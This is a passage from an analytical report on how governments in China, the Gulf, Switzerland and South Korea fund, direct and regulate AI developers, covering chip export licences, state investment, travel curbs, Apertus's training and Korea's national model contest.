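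DeepSeek gained publicity from this, but not necessarily revenue. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run them. A state oil company can use DeepSeek while paying only China Telecom for the servers. State purchasing therefore gives a government less influence over developers that give their models away than the Pentagon had, because the Pentagon had a contract it could cancel.

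Officials are more forceful about chips. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, press reports said that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. In May 2026, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump claimed that Beijing was refusing to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Washington licenses sales of that chip in return for a share of the revenue. The Chinese government has published no general rule against such purchases. It can enforce its guidance on state-funded projects through its power to approve and finance them, but the guidance works on private companies' purchases mainly because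 the same officials control so much else.

The guidance has had results. Chinese designers have 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, and DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips. American export controls also pushed developers towards Chinese chips. DeepSeek's reported worry about Nvidia's prices suggests that developers still want foreign chips when they can get them.

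### What the military buys

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 organisations with two or more awards were companies with no declared state ownership. Most were small suppliers of things like drones, software and data analysis, so the awards are weak evidence about frontier developers.

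Later records mention DeepSeek more directly. In 2025 a US official said that military procurement documents mentioned it more than 150 times. Reporters who read tenders from that year found about a dozen for DeepSeek's models and one for Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what a unit wanted, but not whether it received the system or whether the system worked. Norinco, China's state arms maker, also advertised a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

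DeepSeek did not answer press questions about this. Alibaba denied a White House allegation that it had helped the Chinese military target the United States. In January 2025, the US government restricted exports to Zhipu, alleging that it had aided China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

The Cairo Review maintains that "there is no evidence" that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. That can be true even if many military units use DeepSeek, because the army can use an open model without the developer's help. The original licence for V3 prohibited military use, but DeepSeek's later models, including V4, come under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. So DeepSeek has no veto of the kind Anthropic fought for, and it probably could not have enforced one against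 its own country's army. The lack of evidence is also weak support for the Cairo Review's claim, since the most sensitive contracts would be secret.

### Why direct a company instead of seizing it?

The Chinese government could take over a developer more easily than the American government, but the Cairo Review argues that Beijing doesn't want to. Frontier development depends on researchers who can go elsewhere, on quick decisions and on competition between companies. A nationalised laboratory might get all the chips it wanted and still fall behind because its best researchers had left and those who stayed spent their time reporting to officials. The government can already influence computing, purchases and permission to launch, so it would gain little from ownership.

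DeepSeek's fundraising supports part of this. Liang opened the first round to offer employees shares after rivals began recruiting his researchers, including Luo Fuli, who left to lead Xiaomi's model team. A takeover would make those shares worthless or at least much less attractive. It would also deter the private investors who supplied nearly three-quarters of the second round, about 77 billion yuan, more than the entire national AI fund.

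The government's travel restrictions on AI staff are harder to reconcile with the argument. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials selected them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both articles rely on anonymous sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the companies commented on the May report.

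A separate published regulation, State Council Order No. 841, has been in force since 15 September 2026. It lets authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the bans have no time limit and may come without warning. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) reports the immigration authority's reply that ordinary travel is unaffected. The order applies to people who have broken a rule, so it doesn't explain why researchers accused of nothing need approval for holiday travel.

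The government has also intervened in the sale of a company that had moved abroad. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the authorities restricted two of its founders from leaving China, and that spring the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase, which had already closed (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The office gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and Meta said the deal had complied with the law. By August Manus had begun to separate from Meta (Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*, 2026).

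The state didn't seize Manus, and DeepSeek's researchers still work for Liang. But the argument depends on officials holding back for fear of driving talent away, and here they accepted that risk. Bloomberg warns in both newspapers that engineers with international ambitions may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to keep.

The travel limits also make a future takeover less damaging, because a nationalised developer would lose fewer senior researchers to California if they can't emigrate. They could still move to another Chinese company or do the minimum, so the argument against a takeover keeps some force. It now depends more on motivation and private money than on the risk of emigration.

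The Cairo Review lists conditions that might lead to harsher measures, including a developer that becomes indispensable while resisting official guidance, a serious accident, a crisis over Taiwan and an American breakthrough. It expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access to come first. DeepSeek is the clearest candidate for the first condition. Its plan to list its shares in Shanghai gives the state another means of control, because the exchange and the securities regulator must approve the listing.

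### The same agencies promote and regulate

Several Chinese agencies, rather than a single AI regulator, have authority over developers, and most of them also have a reason to want the developers to succeed.

| Agency | What it promotes, funds or owns | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Set up an investment fund that holds special management shares | Registration of AI services, online content, data security |
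| NDRC | Plans the national computing network | Security review of foreign investment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Supports the AI and chip industries | Telecoms companies and technical standards |
| Ministry of Commerce | Promotes trade and investment | Technology exports |
| SASAC | Owns the central state companies, including the telecoms companies | No general authority over private developers |

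The CAC comes closest to being an independent judge, because its main job is control rather than growth. It is also an office of the Communist Party, so it answers to the same leadership that wants China to lead in AI. Agencies do disagree, and a developer may be able to play one against another. But the Party settles these disputes internally, and a company has little prospect of fighting the government in open court, as Anthropic fought the Pentagon.

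In September 2026 the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If the report is right, state investment did not protect DeepSeek from scrutiny, and more state money arrived the following month despite the inquiry. However, officials who promote AI object to sending Chinese users' data to an American company as much as those who regulate it, so the CAC faced no conflict between the two goals. A harder test would be a dangerous flaw in a new DeepSeek model that could be fixed only by delaying the model while an American rival moved ahead.

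## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: state-owned developers and investors

Ruling families and state funds control the main AI companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and they also buy shares in American developers. By contrast, Chinese state funds own only a few per cent of DeepSeek, which its founder still controls. No Gulf company has a model that competes with the leading American or Chinese models. The Gulf matters to frontier AI because it can offer money and electricity, but it needs American chips, and the US government decides who may have them.

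### Who controls the Emirati organisations

G42, an Abu Dhabi group that sells cloud computing and builds data centres, is the main Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, is a shareholder, and Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat in 2024. That year Mubadala and G42 set up MGX, a company that invests in AI, with Tahnoon as chairman.

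Two public institutions in the UAE train models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. MBZUAI, a state-funded university, developed K2 Think. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) presents K2 Think and G42's Arabic model Jais as signs that the country can compete in AI, though neither is near the frontier.

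The overlap between investors and regulators that Sitaraman and Parek describe is clearest in the council that has set Abu Dhabi's AI policy since January 2024. Tahnoon chairs the council, and its founding members included Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and the heads of Mubadala and the Advanced Technology Research Council. If the council considered making data-centre companies publish their security audits, Tahnoon and Xiao would be voting on a requirement that would burden their own company.

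### Who controls Humain

Humain is Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 and transferred an older AI company to it, according to a press release from PIF and Aramco. Since 1 November 2026, PIF has owned 51 per cent and the oil company Aramco 49 per cent. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash, plus computing and digital assets. The state also controls Aramco, so the deal did not give Humain an independent owner.

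Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both PIF and Humain. He has also chaired the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which originally developed ALLaM, the Arabic model Humain now offers. The authority also enforces the data-protection law and writes AI guidelines. An official there who found that Humain had mishandled personal data would have to take the complaint to Humain's chairman.

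### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the US and UAE governments announced a campus near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. The partners have not published the contracts, so it isn't clear who will own the chips. One gigawatt would be more than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

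American companies are supposed to get most of the campus. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the country up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies' data centres in the UAE.

The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. In August, an executive at Khazna, G42's data-centre company, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and would go to customers that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). But The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October that the first phase's progress was unclear.

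The other 4 gigawatts may never be built on the same site. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes plans to spread the rest of the campus around the country, with some facilities underground and air defences around them. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to destroy but would make the campus less useful for training a large model, which works best with chips close together.

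### Humain's data centres

Humain wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. Its first Nvidia chips arrived in late 2025, and Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* describes a plan for up to 600,000 within three years. By September 2026 Humain was running chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, but the company has not said how many megawatts they use.

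Some of the larger plans already have tenants. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American client will get 50 of the 84 megawatts. A separate company, DataVolt, will own the site at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

| Project | Planned capacity | Who builds or owns it | Who will use it | State in early December 2026 |
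|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | G42 and partners; chip ownership undisclosed | OpenAI and others | First 200 MW due in 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4 GW | Undecided | Mostly American companies | On paper |
| Humain's latest Nvidia order | 84 MW | Humain | 50 MW for an American client; 34 MW for Humain's cloud | First 14 MW due by the end of 2026; the rest from mid-2027, subject to final agreements |
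| Oxagon | 360 MW in the first phase | DataVolt owns and operates the site | Nebius, a European cloud company, up to 50 MW | First 100 MW under construction |
| xAI site | Over 500 MW | Humain with xAI | xAI | Planned |
| Amazon zone in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips | Amazon installs and manages them | Amazon's cloud customers | Planned |
| AMD and Cisco venture | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Humain, AMD and Cisco | Humain's customers | First systems running |

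Humain can't pay for 3 gigawatts of capacity with the money it has announced. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion for a gigawatt, which would make 3 gigawatts cost $90 billion. Aramco's cash, a planned $2.5 billion data-centre fund and the $667 million in loans described in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* add up to about $5.8 billion, enough for roughly 190 megawatts. PIF could provide more, but Humain's chief executive wants to rely less on shareholders. Humain therefore plans to sign up tenants first and borrow against their contracts, which gives large American customers considerable bargaining power over it.

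### Gulf money in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Gulf state funds have invested in all three developers. The companies usually name the investors in a funding round without saying how much each one invested.

| Developer | Investor | Investment | Investor's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | $6.6 billion round, October 2024; bought employees' shares in October 2025 | Undisclosed |
| xAI | MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman | $6 billion round, December 2024 | Undisclosed |
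| xAI | MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | $20 billion round, January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Humain | The same $20 billion round | $3 billion |
| Anthropic | A Mubadala company | Shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX, March 2024 | About $500 million |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | $13 billion round, September 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | MGX, as a co-leader, and the Qatar Investment Authority | $30 billion round, February 2026 | Undisclosed |

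The FTX shares reportedly carried no votes. None of the developers has announced a board seat for a Gulf fund, and the voting terms of the other holdings are not public. Even with votes, Gulf investors would have little influence. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, and before Anthropic went public it gave a trust with no financial stake the power to elect most of its board. Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI, and at the valuation used in that deal they were worth about 0.25 per cent of the merged company.

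American law also encourages these funds to stay passive. The government's Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small foreign stake in a sensitive technology company if the stake comes with a board seat or access to confidential technical information.

### The chip licence

The US government's power over these companies comes from its control of chip exports. Since 2023 exporters have needed a Commerce Department licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf, mainly because officials feared that China would obtain the chips or access to them. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That limit is roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents per company, or about 0.5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

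The US approvals of chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not publish the details. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which supports building more American-aligned compute in the Gulf, urged the department to publish them. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether inspectors visit the sites, who checks the customers, or which violations would stop the next shipment.

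In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, Reuters reports. MGX was one of the original backers of that American project. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would take about a quarter of its economic output each year, so the total deserves some scepticism. Saudi Arabia has promised nearly $1 trillion.

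On 10 July 2026 the United States relaxed its export rules so that the Emirati government, approved Emirati companies and American companies operating in the UAE can get AI chips without individual licences, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the rule widens exceptions to the licensing system but leaves the system in place.

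G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only approved Emirati companies, and their approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives further notice, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. G42 reportedly plans to become an American company with mostly American investors, which might let it keep its access to chips without this approval. Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's favourable export control status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Humain still depends on licences. The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 are about 6 per cent of the number in its three-year plan.

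There seems to be no public count of the chips delivered to either country. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that a first batch had arrived and more were coming (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). Humain expects 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are comparable to those G42 was allowed, to use 14 megawatts. At that rate, G42's original allowance of 35,000 chips would use about 80 of the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE.

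The licence also involves a conflict of interest in Washington, because Trump's Commerce Department will decide whether to extend the approval of a company that his family's business partner controls. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Hindustan Times reports that Trump's financial disclosures show $263 million in income from the sale. Kessler, the head of export controls at Commerce, told Congress he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the family or the company, and the White House denies any conflict. No public evidence shows that the payment influenced the July rule, and the UAE's role in the war is a plausible reason for it.

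### Is the bargain a good one?

The best argument for building in the Gulf is its electricity supply. New AI campuses in the United States can wait years for a grid connection. In the UAE, state companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project meant to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. The National calculates that the first gigawatt of Stargate would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use now, so the country needs the new supply.

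Supporters also argue that if the United States refused to sell the chips, the Gulf states would buy from China and invest there instead. G42's history supports this, since it used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies until American pressure made it give up both. The argument is weaker for the largest projects because China is itself short of good chips.

Critics worry about theft and diversion. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't show that it can keep a data centre secure. The data centres are also within range of Iranian missiles. If American developers come to rely on Gulf capacity, a future administration couldn't withhold chips from the UAE without also withholding them from OpenAI.

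The bargain seems reasonable for running finished models, since a developer can move users to servers elsewhere if a site goes down, though service would be slower. It is much harder to justify for training frontier models or storing their parameters, because a thief who copied the parameters would still have the model after a licence was revoked. Publishing the security conditions would help outsiders judge both uses.

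### Influence on developers

There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has changed an American developer's safety rules, delayed a release or altered a model's answers. The absence of such evidence is only weak evidence that Gulf investors have no influence, because a large investor can make requests in private.

In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei explained why the company would seek Gulf money. He disliked enriching authoritarian rulers but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their capital. He also warned that the hope of further investment could give such investors soft power even if they had no formal rights. In 2024 Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company on national security grounds. Its need for money changed whose investment it would consider, but that doesn't show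 that investors later changed how it built or released Claude.

Humain's investment in Luma AI, a Californian video company, is a more concrete case, although Luma is not a frontier developer. Humain led a $900 million funding round in Luma in November 2025, and Luma soon planned to move computing to Saudi Arabia. In Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, Luma's chief executive gave the new chip approvals as the reason. The investment probably helped too, but the interview doesn't show how much each contributed.

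OpenAI has the most ties to a single Gulf government, that of the United Arab Emirates. MGX is a shareholder, and G42 is building the Stargate UAE data centre. In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to supply models to Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, and signed further deals with Abu Dhabi investment firms, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Emirati officials wanted OpenAI to hand over a user's data or restrict what ChatGPT said about the ruling family, they could exert far more pressure through the data centre and these contracts than through MGX's shares. Although OpenAI could sell its services elsewhere, it could not quickly replace a gigawatt of computing capacity.

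## Switzerland and South Korea: models built with public money

Switzerland and South Korea have both spent public money on their own large language models. In Switzerland, two federal universities trained a model called Apertus on a public supercomputer and published nearly everything about it. South Korea lends chips to private companies that compete to build a national model, and drops some of them at each stage. Neither country has a frontier model yet, though only South Korea was trying to build one. It now plans a second programme costing 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion).

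### Training Apertus on Alps

EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano released the Apertus models in September 2025. The two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) used only openly available text and were unusually strict about consent. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. The team checked these files as they stood in January 2025 and removed text from sites that had opted out, even where an archive had collected it years earlier. During training, the team also did not count the model's errors on some tokens, which makes it hard for the model to reproduce long passages word for word.

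Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. It is a national machine rather than part of EuroHPC, and climate researchers and weather forecasters also use it. The 70-billion-parameter model needed up to 4,096 of the chips over about three months. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that faulty drivers and slow storage delayed the early runs. They also report that preparing the text slowed the file system for other scientists, and that checking websites' opt-outs produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. Governments that buy the chips also need engineers who can keep thousands of them working on one job for months.

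The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS gave more than 10 million hours to Apertus and related models. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, and the telecoms company Swisscom also contributed. The partners don't seem to have published a total that includes salaries.

### Six operations per parameter

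The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, comes from the steps of training. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Tracing the error back through the model takes about two more, and so does calculating how to adjust each parameter. For Apertus, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

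Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 80 times as much. Apertus's training ran at slightly under a third of the chips' maximum speed. At that rate, all of Alps would need nearly five years to match Grok 4's total.

The rule omits the computation models use to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the true figure for Apertus at 6.74 × 10²⁴, 7 per cent higher than the rule gives. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the rule should count only those. SK Telecom's A.X K1, a South Korean model, has 519 billion parameters but uses about 33 billion at a time. The rule also leaves out experiments, failed runs and the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error, which accounts for a large part of Grok 4's total, and the computation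 it estimates is not a measure of a model's quality.

Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* A lack of compute can't explain the whole gap, because Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text. The restrictions on training data probably explain some of it. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data and that their models are weaker as a result.

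An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and added image input, audio input and a reasoning mode, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Apertus 2.0 is now in training on Alps and due in early 2027. It will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure, according to project co-lead Imanol Schlag, quoted in Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. He said the expense was justified because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick gives the American export order against Anthropic in June as the leading example.

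### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national model project in June 2025. The goal was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading frontier models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. The ministry lends the teams chips and helps them with data.

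The ministry had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then opened a place for one more team. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026) reports that Naver, NC AI, Kakao and KT all declined to apply. The start-up Motif Technologies took the place and stayed in the competition until August. The ministry will choose two finalists from the remaining three teams in February 2027, a few months later than planned.

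In the second half of 2026, the ministry is providing about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from 768 in the first half. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) valued this support at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team for six months. That suggests each team gets 1,000 chips, at a plausible price of about $7 per chip-hour. If the three teams were sharing 1,000 chips, the price would be about $20 per chip-hour.

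A team that used all its chips for a single six-month training run, at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the compute used to train Apertus but about a thirty-fifth of that used to train Grok 4.

### What counts as a Korean model?

Each team has to train its model from scratch. Naver Cloud had been a favourite, but the ministry found that it had built its entry by fine-tuning foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. Korean press reports identified the borrowed part as Alibaba's Qwen image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers that a language model can process. Naver said it had developed the core of the model itself. Upstage, accused of copying parameters from a Chinese model, showed its training records at a public meeting, and its accuser apologised.

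Every team uses Nvidia chips and published research, and the Apertus team also adapted its training software from Nvidia's, so "from scratch" can't mean free of foreign technology. If the aim is to stop another country from cutting off South Korea's AI, Naver's borrowing did little harm, because Alibaba can't easily take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. The stricter rule makes more sense as a test of skill, because a company that has never trained an encoder will depend on someone else for the next one.

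Motif arguably passed that test best. According to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, it developed its own architecture, its own method of dividing text into tokens and much of its low-level software. It also had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several difficult benchmarks, but the ministry eliminated it.

| Team and model | Index score, August 2026 | What the evaluators noted | Result |
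|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | Strong technology; less usable | Eliminated |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 37 | In use on the web portal Daum; works with Korean chips | Advanced |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | Mathematics and Korean; large-scale commercial use | Advanced |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Reliability and risk management | Advanced |

Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted the scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only four points in the contest. The best and worst teams in the user evaluation were five points apart.

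*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The objection didn't put Motif back in, as the same three teams were still competing in October. Rewarding usefulness is reasonable, since a model can do well on benchmarks and still be awkward to work with. But the ministry didn't publish the individual rankings, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026), so it is hard for anyone else to check whether it weighed benchmark scores and usefulness fairly.

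### How close did they get?

On the day it eliminated Motif, the ministry announced that South Korea's gap to the world's best model had shrunk from 19 index points to 16, based on Motif's score of 47 and a leading score of 63. In November the ministry's head of AI policy was still giving 47 as the country's score, according to 안 (2026), in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*. The best team still in the contest had scored 37, or 59 per cent of the score of the world's best model. Motif had reached 75 per cent, which was also short of the 95 per cent target.

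Newer figures look far worse. IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* relays a Korean report that the country's main models scored between 8 and 14 on Artificial Analysis's index on 2 December, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. Artificial Analysis had changed the index since August, so the lower scores don't mean the Korean models got worse. The list also left out Motif and included commercial models from outside the contest. Still, Korean models did badly even against their peers. KT's latest scored 11, while the median for comparable models was 31.

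LG says it has improved quickly. Its K-EXAONE 2.5, which it made free to use in November, narrowly beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on three of four tests of multi-step work, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. But LG ran the tests itself, and Flash is DeepSeek's lightweight model.

The South Korean government has in effect conceded that its original target is getting harder to reach. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the contest would continue and would aim to get closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. The separate 4.7 trillion won programme, due to start in March 2027, would pursue frontier AI. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt this split. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was also meant to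 produce a frontier model. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national model if the new programme produces a better one.

### What the public got

Six months of chips for one Korean team cost about two and a half times the rental value of Apertus's main run, and the ministry is supporting three teams. Spreading the money hedges against one team failing, but it also means that no team gets all 3,000 chips the ministry is paying for, which might have been enough for a noticeably stronger model.

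The Korean models are probably more capable than Apertus. They are newer, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the larger Apertus model. There is no recent score for comparing them, however, because Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instruct* gives no index result for that model. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

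Apertus is much more open than LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. Anyone can download its parameters, training code and tools for reconstructing the data, and use them commercially. LG has released its model's parameters, but few people have the hardware to run a model that large. Apertus has become a little less open, however. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades the training-data summaries required by EU law, gave the first version an A for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gives the newer version a C, partly because its summary doesn't explain how the team used web crawlers.

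The two countries also differ in who owns the models. The Swiss universities maintain Apertus themselves. In South Korea the companies keep the models they develop, and the loan of chips doesn't appear to give the state any share in them. Where a company releases a model's parameters, the public can at least keep a copy and use it under the licence.

Most AI users in both countries have not adopted the national models. Switzerland's Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, but its community manager knew of only about 70 outside deployments. It does best in translation, and the canton of Ticino is adopting it for administrative documents. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for a city information service but has not used it for clients, because the model's answers weren't faithful enough to their sources. In South Korea, companies and government offices use the national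 models for tasks such as analysing court rulings, but about 91 per cent of people who used an AI app in October used ChatGPT.

The South Korean government is now creating demand for Korean models through a public service called "AI for Everyone", which it plans to open on 15 December. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are developing the service with partners. At least half of each group's model use must come from its own Korean models and another 30 per cent from those of other Korean companies, leaving at most 20 per cent for foreign models. The government said the service reaches 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services. An industry source quoted by IT之家 wanted the government to publish the method behind that figure and how much the tests had relied on foreign models.

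### The ministry that runs the contest

Switzerland has no general AI law or AI regulator. Its government decided in 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and amend existing laws where necessary. The federal data protection commissioner can investigate how the universities handle personal data. Parliament elects the commissioner, who has no part in running Apertus.

The EU can also regulate Apertus when the Swiss offer it there. Training the larger model took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, including the extra training for version 1.5. That is below the 10²⁵ at which EU law normally presumes "systemic risk". Apertus 2.0 may reach that threshold, since 4,096 of Alps's chips could perform that many operations in about three months of uninterrupted work. The European Commission, which doesn't run the project, would then examine the model's safety.

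In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT runs the contest and also enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and sets further requirements for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations may also have to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry. The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct violations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act also requires the government to promote the industry, including by supporting research, training data and data centres.

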